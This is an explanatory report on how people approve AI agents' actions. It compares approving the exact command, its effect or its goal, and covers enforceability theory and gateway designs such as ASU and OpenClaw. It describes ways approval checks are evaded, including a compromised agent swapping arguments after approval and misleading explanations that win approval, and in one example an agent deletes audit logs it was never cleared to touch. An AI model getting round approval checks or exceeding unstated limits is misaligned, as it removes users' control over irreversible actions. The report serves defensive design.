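# Approving an AI Agent's Exact Command, Its Effect or Its Goal

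## Three things a person can approve

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools that run shell commands, edit files, send email or pay invoices. Some of these calls do irreversible harm, so most agent products ask a person for permission before making the riskier ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production systems and found such an approval step in 15.

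A person who presses "approve" may be agreeing to the exact command on the screen, to the change they expect it to make, or to the goal behind it. Usually the command makes the expected change and serves the goal, so the distinction doesn't matter. It matters when the files, the command or the plan change after the person has answered. A system that recorded only the command or only the goal can then do damage even though the approval was genuine, and the kind of damage depends on which one it recorded.

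### From proposal to execution

The model requests an action by writing a call, which names a tool and gives its arguments. The runtime, the program that runs the agent and has access to files and services, executes the call. If the runtime's settings require consent for that call, the runtime first suspends the agent and asks the user. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal agents, the user can approve, deny or modify the call. Approval resumes execution. A denial goes back to the agent as a message it can reason about, so the agent may well propose something else.

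The user's answer is stored as an approval record, which contains what the person approved, who they were, how long the approval lasts and how many times it can be used. Just before execution, the runtime compares this record with the call it is about to run. The comparison cannot catch a change to anything the record leaves out.

Security engineers call the weakness in this arrangement the gap between time of check and time of use. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) takes its definition from a 1996 paper on file access by Matt Bishop and Michael Dilger: a program checks a condition, then acts as if it still holds when it no longer does. In a typical attack, somebody swaps a file, or redirects a link to it, after the permission check but before the program opens the file. One classic defence makes check and use a single indivisible step, but Lilienthal and Hong point out that agents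 have no ready equivalent because the model reasons between tool calls. The gaps they timed lasted a second or two. Human approval extends the gap for as long as the person takes, and *SemaClaw* is designed for "arbitrary approval delays". Freezing the disk until the user finishes reading would prevent changes, but nobody else could work on it in the meantime.

Circumstances can change while a request waits for approval. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent with two sessions open on the same file. One session queues a write for approval, and the other then obtains its own approval and saves a newer version. The user's approval of the queued write was valid when given, but before carrying it out, the runtime confirms only the user, path, operation and permission version. It doesn't check the file's current version, so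 it overwrites the newer work. In *Approved Too Late* (2026), a language model does the approving, and its verdict can also expire because the controlled system keeps changing between the check and the approved action.

The call can also change after the user approves it. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) point to released agent products that ran a different call from the one the user had approved. Their own attacks include a compromised agent that substitutes new arguments after the click. The call can change without an attacker too, because an agent that meets an error will often replan its remaining steps, and a revised step may be a call that nobody has seen.

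### A disk that is nearly full

Suppose a build server has a 1,000 GB disk that holds 950 GB. The user wants the disk under 80% full so that tonight's build can run, which means that more than 150 GB has to go. The agent looks around and proposes:

```
rm -r /srv/cache/2025-*
```

`rm -r` deletes directories and everything in them. The asterisk is a wildcard, which the shell replaces with every matching name it finds when the command runs. The preview shows 12 directories, one for each month of 2025, and 210 GB deleted, which leaves 740 GB. The user approves. Three variations on what happens next show how the command, the change and the goal differ.

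**Variation A (same command, different effect).** Before the command runs, a colleague's job writes a thirteenth matching directory, `/srv/cache/2025-fixtures`, which holds the only copy of some test data. The command text is unchanged, but it now deletes 13 directories. Somebody who checked only the free space afterwards would not notice the difference. If the new directory holds 5 GB, disk usage rises to 955 GB and the command removes 215 GB, which leaves 740 GB in use, the same figure as in the preview.

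Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, describes a real counterpart from software deployment. A reviewer approves a file called `deploy.yml`, which runs Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from a directory of configuration files. The approval record keeps a digest of `deploy.yml`, a short fingerprint of its contents that changes if the file changes. Somebody then edits one of the configuration files to give a role permission to write to a storage bucket. `deploy.yml` still matches its digest, so the check passes and the run deploys a permission that the approval never covered. Such edits appear in the ordinary history of public repositories, with no attacker involved. The time between approval and execution can also be long. Hossen considers standing approvals, which let a matching command run again without a new approval request and can last for weeks.

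**Variation B: different command, same effect.** The agent deletes the same 12 directories with another command:

```
rm -r /srv/cache/2025-{01..12}
```

Here the shell writes out twelve fixed names instead of searching for matches. The command deletes the same directories and leaves the same 740 GB. If anything, it is the better command, because it would not have deleted the thirteenth directory in variation A. But a program that compares its text with the command the user approved will still find a mismatch.

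In **Variation C**, the agent meets the goal but breaks a condition the user never stated. Another process is using the cache, so the agent can't delete it and removes 200 GB of logs instead. Disk usage drops to 750 GB, and the build can run. But an audit needs those logs. Nobody had mentioned logs, so the user never said to keep them.

A more careful agent might have stopped to ask in variation C, but Wang and colleagues argue that better models will not remove the difficulty altogether. They say an action can look relevant to the task and still cross a boundary the user never stated, and no model can recover information that is missing from the prompt. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) contrasts this with older software, where access rules set precise limits. An agent gets its authority from instructions in ordinary language, which are ambiguous and depend on context.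 In the example, that context was an audit the agent had no particular reason to know about.

### Literal, effect and intent binding

Let *s* be the state of the world, here mainly the contents of the disk, and let *a* be an action, meaning one exact call. *T(s, a)* is the state that results from doing *a* in *s*. The user approves the proposed call *a₀* when the state is *s₀*. At execution, the state is *s₁* and the call is *a₁*. The preview therefore calculates *T(s₀, a₀)*, while the execution produces *T(s₁, a₁)*. In variation A the state has changed, in variation B the call has, and in variation C both have.

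**Literal binding** permits only the exact call that the user saw, with the same tool and the same arguments:

*a₁ = a₀*

This condition does not involve the state. To test it, a program first writes both calls in a single standard form, called a canonical form, so that equal calls compare as equal.

**Effect binding** permits only a stated change to the world, whichever call produces it. Let *D(s, s′)* be the list of differences between two states, and let *Δ* be the approved change set, the list of state changes that the approver accepts for one execution. The condition is:

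*D(s₁, T(s₁, a₁)) = Δ*

In the example, *Δ* contains the removal of twelve named directories and nothing else. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of this kind for its runtime, EffectMatch. In the paper's invoice example, an application approves one change, the status of invoice 4711 from pending to paid. The database also has a trigger, a rule that fires on updates, which inserts a notification. The approved call runs and reports success, but the equation fails because the observed changes include the notification as well as the approved change. "Nothing else" has to mean no other change within an observation boundary, the part of the world in which the system can detect every change an action makes.

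**Intent binding** permits whatever serves a stated goal within stated limits. Let *G* be the goal condition, which is true of some states and false of others, and let *L* stand for the limits:

*G(T(s₁, a₁))* is true and *L(s₁, a₁)* is true

In the disk example, *G* is true whenever the disk holds less than 800 GB. *L* might allow deletions only inside `/srv/cache`, or it might be empty. If a task takes several steps, *G* only has to be true after the last one, while *L* has to hold at every step.

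Papers do not agree on these names. Kodathala and colleagues use "effect binding" for a design that computes a digest from the tool, its arguments and the context of the call, and then executes only the call that matches. In the terms above, that is literal binding, because the approval is tied to the call and not to its effect on the disk.

| Binding | What it fixes | What it leaves free | A: thirteenth directory | B: other command | C: audit logs |
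|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | The tool and its arguments | The state in which the call runs, and so its effect | Permits | Refuses | Refuses |
| Effect | The change to the world | The call that produces the change | Refuses | Permits | Refuses |
| Intent | The goal and the stated limits | The call, and every change that the goal and limits do not mention | Permits, unless a limit covers the new directory | Permits | Permits, unless a limit covers the logs |

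In these cases, effect binding gives the answers most users would want, partly because of how the cases are set up. Suppose a cleanup job removes one of the twelve directories before the agent starts. Deleting the rest is harmless and still frees enough space, but the changes no longer equal *Δ*, so a strict check would block it. In variation C, effect binding protects the logs but leaves the disk full, so if the user has gone to bed, the build doesn't run. Effect binding also requires knowing *T(s₁, a₁)* before the change becomes permanent, which is possible only in some systems.

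Intent binding is attractive because it takes less of the user's time. Wang and colleagues observe that a single request such as "refactor the authentication module" can produce dozens of prompts, one for each file write, shell command and service call, whereas approving the goal would take only one. But the protection it gives depends entirely on *L*. A limit that confines deletions to `/srv/cache` would have stopped variation C but not variation A, since the test data was inside the cache. The user would have needed a different limit to stop A, perhaps that the agent may delete nothing newer than the preview, and few people would think of that in advance.

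A system can also tie an approval to both the call and the state. If *T* always gives the same result for the same inputs, then fixing *a₀* and *s₀* also fixes the effect, and variation A cannot occur. Hossen discusses a version that software teams already use, in which they approve a complete snapshot of a repository and run exactly that snapshot. This works where a run can use a snapshot, but any later edit, even an unrelated one, ends the approval. On a busy shared disk, the approval would expire almost immediately.

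### One deletion under several descriptions

The notation treats command, change and goal as separate objects, although an agent that deletes the twelve directories performs only one action. Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) held that the same action can have many descriptions, and that the person who performs it may know it under some of them and not others. *Anscombe’s Intention*, from God and the Good Life, reprints the example of a man sawing a plank, who is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. He may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's, even though sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action.

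Another of Anscombe's examples shows how descriptions of a single action can be ordered. A man moves his arm up and down to pump water, which he does to fill a house's water supply, which he does to poison the people who live there. Each description gives the intention with which he does what the previous one describes. His moving arm also casts a shadow on some rocks. That description is equally true, but it does not belong in the series because casting the shadow is no part of why he is pumping.

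The deletion has a series too. The agent runs `rm` in order to delete twelve directories, in order to free 210 GB, in order to bring the disk under 80%, in order to let the build run. With literal binding, the person approves running the command. With effect binding, they approve deleting the directories, and with intent binding, they approve bringing the disk under 80%. In variation A, "destroying the only copy of the test data" also describes what happens, but like the shadow, it is outside the series, so a person who asks the agent why it is running the command will not learn about it.

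Donald Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001) includes an example with the same structure, from a 1963 essay. Someone flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions. The wish to turn on the light explains why the person flipped the switch but not why they alerted the prowler, even though these are the same action. Davidson adds that the action happened at a precise moment and in a particular way, while the wish specified none of those details: "Any one of an indefinitely large number of actions would satisfy the want".

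An approval given in advance, like a wish, describes a kind of event. The user cannot point to a deletion that has not happened yet, and so can only approve a deletion of some kind. This is true even of literal binding. "A run of this exact text" fits a run at noon and a run at one o'clock, and by one o'clock there may be a thirteenth directory. Literal binding gives the agent less choice than intent binding in what to type, but it still describes a class of possible events, and those events can differ in ways that matter a great deal to the user.

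Onora O'Neill argues in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001) that consent, like belief or hope, takes a description as its object. Consenting to an act under one description does not automatically mean consenting to what that description logically implies, to the act's causal consequences or to its more specific aspects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* likewise treats consent as given to another person's act under a certain description. In a later article, *Some limits of informed consent*, O'Neill applied the point to events at Alder Hey, an English hospital. Some parents who had consented to the removal of tissue objected that they had never consented to the removal of organs. On O'Neill's view, the parents were right as a matter of logic, even though organs are made of tissue.

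O'Neill wrote about patients, for whom consent guards against deception and coercion, but the logical point also applies to the owner of a disk. In variation A, the user agreed to delete whatever matches `2025-*`. Once the thirteenth directory exists, that entails deleting the test data, but the user has not agreed to delete the test data. In variation C, the user agreed to make room. That agreement doesn't cover deleting the logs, which is one specific way of making room, or the trouble with the audit that results.

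Some users surely read an asterisk as "whatever matches" and accept the risk when they approve it, so literal binding gives them what they asked for. Other users read the list of twelve directories in the preview and hardly glanced at the pattern. The click is the same in both cases, so the approval record has to specify which description counts. The practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared whether an action was allowed, but also whether it matched what they had meant and could be reversed. The study recommends that permission systems keep what an agent may do separate from what the user actually asked for.

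Longer descriptions do not solve the problem. O'Neill notes that a description can always be expanded, and that forms full of specific propositions turn consent into box-ticking. She proposes instead to give people a limited amount of accurate information, easy access to more, and an easy way to withdraw. A preview can provide the information, for example by showing a count of directories that expands into the full list. Withdrawal is harder to provide because some actions can't be undone. O'Neill concedes that a patient cannot have an appendix put back, and `rm` keeps no copy of what it deletes. The user can change their mind only until the command runs, and if they have stopped watching by then, the only protection left is whatever the runtime checks at that moment.

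## What a program can check when an action runs

Just before a call executes, the runtime has access to that call, earlier calls and whatever part of the disk it can read. It has no information about what the agent will do next, or what the agent would have done if the disk had been different. Computer scientists worked out what a program with these limits can enforce long before there were AI agents. Their results imply that literal binding is easy to enforce, and that effect binding is enforceable where the runtime can detect the changes and hold them back. Intent binding consists of limits, which a program can enforce, and a goal, which it can only wait for the agent to reach.

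### Enforcing a rule by stopping the agent

An execution monitor is a program that watches an agent's steps and can stop one before it takes effect. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only stop the program it watches. Firewalls are monitors of this kind, and so is a runtime that compares each tool call with an approval record.

Such a monitor observes one run at a time, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. The monitor cannot observe future steps, so later steps must not be able to undo a violation. It also has to intervene at a particular step, so any run that breaks the rule must do so after finitely many steps. Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Formally, if *P* is the set of runs that a rule permits, then *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* begins with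 a finite sequence of steps that no continuation can turn into a run in *P*.

"Delete nothing outside `/srv/cache`" is a safety property, because deleting a single file outside that directory violates it permanently. Safety properties can also depend on history. In Schneider's example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file, so the monitor only has to remember whether a read has happened. A monitor can enforce a single-use approval in the same way, by counting how often it has been used.

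A rule is a liveness property if every finite sequence of steps can be continued in a way that satisfies it. "Disk usage eventually drops below 80%" is one example, because even after a hundred failed attempts, the agent might delete the right directory on the next. A monitor cannot enforce such a rule by stopping the agent. In Schneider's commercial example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

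Adding a deadline to an "eventually" requirement makes it a safety property, because a missed deadline shows up in finite time. That doesn't always make it enforceable. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Halting the program can't enforce this rule, because the clock keeps running. If the limit counts execution steps instead, halting does prevent a violation, but it may not achieve what the rule was meant to achieve. For example, a monitor could enforce "no twentieth call while the disk is over 80%" by stopping the agent after the nineteenth call, leaving the disk over 80%.

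Schneider found that a monitor that can also refuse a step and let the program try another, as agent runtimes do, can enforce no more rules than one that can only halt the program. In practice, it matters more whether the monitor detects every way of performing an action. A ban on sending messages works only if the definition of "send" covers every way to send one. An agent can delete files with `rm`, with `find -delete` or from a Python script, and a monitor that recognises only `rm` will miss the other two.

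### Monitors that hold back or insert steps

Besides halting a program, a monitor can suppress a step and let the program continue, insert steps of its own, or do both. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied these monitors in *Edit Automata* and called those that can do both edit automata. They require that such a monitor's output obey the rule, and that a run that already obeyed the rule keep its meaning.

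One of their examples requires users to log in with authentication. On the system they describe, an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one is equivalent to the authenticated login alone. If a monitor that can only halt the run allows the unauthenticated login, the authenticated one may never come. If it halts, it may stop a run that was about to comply. A monitor that can suppress steps drops the unauthenticated login and waits. If an authenticated login follows, the result is equivalent to what the user did, and if it doesn't, nobody has logged in.

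The advantage of suppressing and inserting steps comes from being able to wait. If the monitor must release each permitted step before it looks at the next, it gains nothing from suppressing or inserting and can again enforce only safety properties. Ligatti and colleagues proved this for programs that can take steps in any order. They note that interactive programs often require this immediate release because they need the result of one action before they can continue. An agent usually does too, since it reads the output of one command before it writes the next.

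*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) finds the same boundary for agents whose calls are irreversible. One example is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton can enforce this rule by holding the payment in a buffer until the confirmation arrives, then releasing both. A gate that must decide on the payment immediately cannot, because it can't retract a payment it has allowed, and blocking the payment would also stop runs in which the confirmation would have come. `rm` presents the same problem unless the system can hold back the deletion before it becomes permanent.

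### Rules that no single run can break

Rules about secrets often fall outside both categories. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system that can output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit on any run. It satisfies the rule that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret, because it can output 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. A second system always outputs the secret bit, which breaks the rule. But every run of the second system is also a possible run of the first, so a monitor that records an output of 1 while the secret is 1 cannot determine which system produced it. Clarkson and Schneider use the term hyperproperties for rules about a whole set of runs.

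The owner of the build server might let the agent read the audit logs but forbid their contents from influencing any email it sends. Testing that would require knowing what the agent would have written if the logs had been different. A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as no email after reading the logs, but this also blocks harmless emails. Another approach, taint tracking, labels sensitive data and follows the label to the output. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) shows that this can catch direct copying, with some false alarms. But taint tracking misses cases where the sensitive data only affects which branch the program takes, for example whether it sends an email at all. Tracking those cases too means rejecting nearly everything the agent discloses after it reads the sensitive data.

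Newer methods don't limit a monitor to the single run it observes. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) describes a monitor that builds other runs to compare with the observed one, using functions supplied with the rule. In the email example, someone would have to supply a function that reliably produces what the agent would have done with different logs, which seems hard when a language model chooses the steps.

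### Predicting an effect and measuring it

With effect binding, the program must instead work out what a command does. For `rm -r /srv/cache/2025-{01..12}`, it can do this by expanding the names and looking at the disk. But agents also run scripts, and a script can contain any computation.

Rice's theorem, a classical result in the theory of computation, limits what anyone can learn from reading a script. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove a version for actions in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. If a rule judges programs only by the actions they perform, and permits some programs and forbids others, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether the rule permits it. For example, a script could run an unrelated computation and delete the audit logs only if that computation finishes. An algorithm that could always tell whether such scripts delete the logs could also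 tell whether any computation finishes, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

The script can be short and look ordinary. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. Certifying that this program is harmless would require proving Goldbach's conjecture. No counterexample is known below 4 × 10¹⁸, so a test run of any practical length would show nothing wrong.

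A time limit makes the question decidable, since a checker can run the script in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, until time is up. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so a checker that answers before the time limit is wrong about that program. Simulations with 2.2 million random programs indicate that such cases come from adversaries and seldom arise by chance. Random programs differ from cleanup scripts, but this suggests that a preview may predict the effects of ordinary work fairly well and still be a poor defence against a compromised agent.

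Checking a script's actions as it runs is much easier than predicting them. Amer and colleagues point out that a monitor can enforce a ban on listed actions exactly, provided it observes every action and can stop each one. It checks only the next action, so it doesn't have to predict how the script will end. Prediction becomes necessary again when the harm lies in the content of an action. If the agent saves a script for a coworker to run later, the file write itself is ordinary, and judging what the script will do is undecidable. A monitor on the coworker's machine could still stop the harmful action when the script runs.

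A program can also compare the disk before and after a command runs. *EPISTEME* (2026) does this for coding agents. The model has to declare what kind of act each shell command is and give a reason. The system then runs the command and records any mismatch between the declaration and the changes to the workspace. This catches a wrong effect without having to predict it, but only after the command has run.

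A before-and-after comparison also includes changes that other processes made while the command was running. If a colleague's job saves a file while `rm` is running, that file appears in the list of differences. To separate the command's changes from the others, the system has to record which process made each change or run the command where no other process can write.

### Which bindings a program can enforce

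**Literal binding** requires *a₁ = a₀*. Both calls are finite, so a program can always determine whether they match before execution. "Run only the approved call" is a safety property, so a monitor that can stop execution is enough to enforce it. The check accepts variation A and rejects B and C. A more tolerant check could include a special rule that treats the two deletion commands in B as equivalent, but by Rice's theorem no general test can decide whether two programs behave the same way.

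Checking that a call equals the approved one doesn't show whether the approval was wise. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) makes this point about its protocol, which accepts only the call committed to earlier. The protocol detects a recipient substituted after that commitment, but not a recipient that was wrong from the start. The paper calls its protocol "intent binding", but in this report's terms the equality check is literal binding.

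**Effect binding** requires the observed changes to equal *Δ*, the approved change set. Nothing outside *Δ* may change, which is a safety property, but everything in *Δ* must change too, and a monitor can't bring that about by halting execution. Suppose the thirteenth directory in variation A had been called `2025-06-fixtures`. The shell sorts the matching names, so `rm` reaches it after deleting the first six months. A monitor that observes individual file deletions can save the test data by stopping `rm` there, but only half of the approved directories will have been deleted. A monitor that observes only tool calls can't stop `rm` partway, because the whole command is a single step at that level.

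The system can solve this by holding back the command's changes. It lets the command finish, compares the complete result with *Δ*, and makes the changes permanent only if the two match. It then accepts B, and refuses A and C before any data is lost. Without a way to hold the changes, the comparison gives the same verdicts, but it refuses A and C only after the test data or the logs are gone.

**Intent binding** also has two parts. Clarkson and Schneider cite a theorem that every rule about single runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. The limits *L* must hold at every step, which is a safety property. The goal *G* must become true at some point, which is a liveness property unless it has a deadline.

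If deletions are confined to `/srv/cache`, a monitor can stop variation C before it deletes the first log file. For *G*, a program can read the disk usage when the build is due to start. Without the limit on deletions, all three variations pass. If the disk were still full, the check would report a failure but could not free space. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) likewise finds that successfully blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that the agent completes its task safely.

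If a goal has no deadline, a program can confirm success but never failure, because the agent might still succeed later. A standing goal, such as bringing the disk back under 80% whenever it fills up, is even harder to check, because the disk may fill up again after the agent has succeeded once.

If the user has stated no limit, as in variation C, no sequence of steps counts as a violation, so a monitor has nothing to test. An instruction to "delete nothing important" would not have helped an ordinary program much either. According to Ray, a counter can enforce a cap on total transfers to one recipient, but a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients requires a fallible judge to decide what counts as personal data.

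| Check | What the program compares | When | What it must observe | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal binding | The next call and the approved call | Before execution | Every route by which the agent can act | Whether the state has changed, or whether the approved call was a mistake |
| Effect binding, by prediction | The code's likely effect and the approved change set | Before execution | The code and the current state | The effect of every possible program |
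| Effect binding, by measurement | The actual changes and the approved change set | After a finite run | Every change within the observation boundary | Changes outside the boundary; it also comes too late to prevent harm |
| Effect binding, with changes held | The actual changes and the approved change set | After the run, before the changes become permanent | Every change within the boundary, all of which the system must be able to hold | Changes outside the boundary |
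| Intent binding: stated limit on actions | The next step and the limit | Before each step | Each step, in enough detail to apply the limit | Whether the user needed other limits |
| Intent binding: goal with a deadline | The state and the goal | At the deadline | The part of the state that the goal mentions | What else the agent changed on the way |
| Intent binding: goal without a deadline | The state and the goal | At any time | The part of the state that the goal mentions | That the agent has failed |
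| Intent binding: unstated condition | Nothing | Never | Nothing | Any violation |

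## Approving the exact command

To enforce literal binding, a program only has to check that the call it executes is equal to the call that was approved. Several widely used agent frameworks still get this wrong, some because they check one copy of the call and execute another. It is also hard to decide what counts as part of a call, since the same text can run in a different directory or read a different file.

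Banks dealt with a simpler version of the problem before agents existed. When a customer in the European Union confirms a remote payment with a code, Delegated Regulation 2018/389 requires the code to be specific to the amount and the payee. The customer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code. Without this rule, known as dynamic linking, a code meant for a €20 payment could confirm one for €2,000. Kodathala and colleagues use the rule as their model for agent approvals.

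Two fields cover most of what a customer cares about in a payment. But an email has recipients, a subject, a body and attachments, and a mistake in any of them can do harm, so approval of an agent's email has to cover the whole call. Even with two fields, somebody has to decide what goes in them. Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties a payment to the merchant's identifier, but its sample approval card shows a name that the merchant chose. Two merchants with the same name would look identical to the customer, although their identifiers would differ.

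### From a call to a digest

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called Agent Step-Up, or ASU. It runs on a separate computer and holds the credentials for the mail server, the file system and other services, so the agent can act only by sending calls to the gateway. They call its binding "effect binding", but it is literal binding.

ASU first puts the call in canonical form, so that changing the order of the arguments or writing 10 as 10.0 makes no difference. It turns the call into a descriptor *d*, which lists the tool, the arguments with their types, every recipient or path among them, the user, the session, the agent, and the times of issue and expiry. It makes relative paths absolute, converts email addresses to lower case, and stores a shell command as a list of arguments instead of a line of text. Each tool has a fixed list of permitted arguments, and ASU refuses a call that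 contains any others. The descriptor does not include the agent's explanation of the call.

ASU then writes the descriptor according to the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), a published standard for key order, spacing and number formats, and computes a digest of the result with the hash function SHA-256, written *H*:

*h = H(JCS(d))*

Nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, so in practice equal digests mean equal descriptors.

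Small departures from the standard can produce mismatched digests. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit ties approvals to calls in much the same way, but it writes decimal numbers as Python does. Kodathala and colleagues found that for three of five sample numbers, a checker written in another programming language would compute a different digest. This failure is safe because it blocks a valid approval and never admits a wrong one.

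It is worse if the canonical form merges calls that differ. Lower-casing an email address is usually harmless, but lower-casing a Linux path would merge the separate directories `/srv/cache/Backup` and `/srv/cache/backup`, so approval to delete one would cover the other. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a similar checkpoint between agents and their tools, is meant to give equivalent actions identical forms whatever syntax the agent used. This is feasible for structured calls with known fields, but Rice's theorem rules it out for arbitrary scripts, so a canonical form can cover only the equivalences its designers thought of.

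### Signing the approval and using it once

ASU's policy settings determine whether it runs the call, refuses it or requires approval. If the call needs approval, ASU stores the descriptor and gives the agent only an identifier for the pending request. The user opens the approval page on their phone. ASU generates the page from the stored descriptor and shows the agent's text only in a box marked as untrusted. Values appear in quotation marks with their types, so that two different calls cannot produce the same page. For the disk cleanup, the page would list the paths in the command.

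If the user agrees, a passkey on the phone signs a challenge. A passkey is a private key that stays on the device, and a challenge is the value that a server asks it to sign. ASU computes the challenge *c* from five values:

*c = H(JCS(t, h, i, n, g))*

The first, *t*, is a fixed label for this version of the protocol. The digest *h* ties the signature to the call, and the identifier *i* ties it to one pending request. ASU uses each nonce *n* only once, so an old signature is not valid for a new request. The last value, *g*, is empty unless the user has also agreed to similar calls in future. ASU stores each value under its own field name and hashes the names too. If it only joined the values together, the pair "12" and "3" and the pair "1" and "23" would both become "123", and one signature would be valid for two approvals.

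When the agent retries with the identifier, ASU marks the approval as consumed and executes the stored descriptor. The agent doesn't need to resend the arguments. If it resends them anyway and their digest differs from *h*, ASU runs nothing. The change from "approved" to "consumed" is indivisible, so two simultaneous retries cannot both succeed. A crash just after that change would leave the approval consumed and the deletion possibly half done, because "at most once" doesn't guarantee that the command finishes.

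Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with a version of the gateway whose approvals named only the run or session. In their scripted trials, which used simulated approvers, attacks that changed the arguments after approval or reused a spent approval always succeeded against that version and never against ASU. They present this as the expected result and do not claim to have invented the parts. Microsoft's toolkit and an earlier protocol called SUDP also tie a fresh approval to the digest of one operation. ASU added little delay. On a laptop, it took 3.5 milliseconds to answer a call that needed approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify the passkey's signature, excluding network delays and the user's decision time.

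### What the proofs establish

Kodathala and colleagues also modelled ASU in Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols or finds attacks that break them. The agent in the model is completely hostile. It chooses every call and every explanation, sees everything the gateway returns and can send the gateway any message. The proofs cover any number of sessions and rely on up to three hypotheses:

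- The person decides from the fields that the gateway wrote and ignores the agent's explanation.
- Only the owner of the phone can register the user's first passkey.
- The approval page shows the same call whose challenge it passes to the passkey. Passkeys sign challenges without displaying them, so the phone can't check this itself.

Under all three, Tamarin proves that a call executes only if the user had already approved that exact call for that request. It proves without any of them that one approval leads to at most one execution. If only the phone's owner can register a passkey, it also follows that the user's passkey signed the digest of whatever ran. Anyone with the matching public key can check that signature, even if the approval page displayed false information, but the signature doesn't show what the person saw.

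When the researchers removed any one hypothesis, Tamarin found a counterexample. For instance, a user who reads only a misleading explanation can approve a payment they would otherwise have refused, and the signature is still valid. Tamarin checked 53 statements about ASU and several weaker designs, and each came out true or false as the researchers had expected.

These proofs cover a model of the gateway, not the roughly 5,600 lines of Python that implement it. The model omits expiry times and nonces. It also leaves out the disk, so the proofs establish that *a₁ = a₀* but nothing about the result.

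### How much of the call to fix

In variation A, a record of the command's text does not protect the thirteenth directory. But the runtime could instead expand the asterisk when the agent proposes the call, show the user the result and store this list:

```
["rm", "-r", "/srv/cache/2025-01", "/srv/cache/2025-02",
 ..., "/srv/cache/2025-12"]
```

At execution, it passes the list directly to `rm`, without a shell. `rm` deletes the twelve approved directories but not the test data in `2025-fixtures`, which is not on the list. Disk usage falls to 745 GB, low enough for the build. Here literal binding works better than effect binding, which would have refused the wildcard command and left the disk full.

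Expansion also handles variation B. `2025-{01..12}` expands to the same twelve names in the same order, so the two commands have the same canonical form, and approval of one covers the other.

A list of arguments can still contain an unexpanded pattern. Agents often run commands through a shell, and the list is then `["bash", "-c", "rm -r /srv/cache/2025-*"]`, with the asterisk inside the third argument. ASU flags such calls on the approval page. Leaving out the shell without expanding the pattern doesn't work, because `rm` would look for a directory with an actual asterisk in its name.

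Other things outside the command text can change what it does:

| What can change | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Working directory | Relative paths start from it | `rm -r cache/2025-01` deletes something else when it runs in another directory |
| Environment variables | The command may use their values | `rm -r "$CACHE"/2025-01` depends on the value of `CACHE` |
| Executable | The system searches several directories for a program called `rm` and runs the first it finds | An update installs another `rm` in a directory that comes earlier in the search |
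| Links in a path | `/srv/cache` may be a link to a directory elsewhere | An administrator points the link at a new disk |
| Files the command reads | A script holds instructions that the command line does not show | `sh cleanup.sh` runs whatever `cleanup.sh` contains by then |

OpenClaw, a runtime that lets agents run commands on a user's own machines, covers most of this list. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, an approval for a command on a paired machine fixes the working directory, the exact argument list, any environment settings in the request and, where applicable, the path of the executable. OpenClaw stores these details as a plan in the approval record and later runs that plan, discarding any edits to the command or directory. It checks the executable again just before launch and does not run the command if the executable's name now leads to another program.

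For scripts, OpenClaw tries to identify one local file and refuses to run the command if that file changes after approval. If it can't identify exactly one file, it doesn't allow approval. The documentation calls this check "best-effort" because a script can load other files in ways the runtime doesn't track.

### Files behind the approved file

What a script does often depends on other files. In Hossen's example, a deployment file stays the same while the configuration it uses changes. In each of 20 public repositories, Hossen took one file that a reviewer might approve, such as a deployment workflow, and traced the other files that determine what happens when it runs. The resulting sets contain between 2 and 44 files, with a median of 5.

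The study then examines up to 500 commits, or saved changes, in each repository. Of 5,251 commits, 542 changed at least one file in the set. In 296 of these, or 54.6%, the approved file itself stayed the same, so checking its digest would not have revealed the change.

A few projects strongly influence this figure. Three repositories account for 203 of the 296 commits, and without the largest contributor the share falls to 43.6%. When Hossen resampled the 20 repositories, the 95% interval ran from 35.6% to 70.6%. The study also searched specifically for projects in which one file leads to others, so the result doesn't describe software in general. The share varies by type of project. Charts and settings behind a deployment workflow change far more often than the workflow, and in those projects the approved file stayed the same in 145 of 184 relevant commits. Where a program generates the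 workflow files, the generator and its output usually change together, and the approved file stayed the same in 1 of 24 commits.

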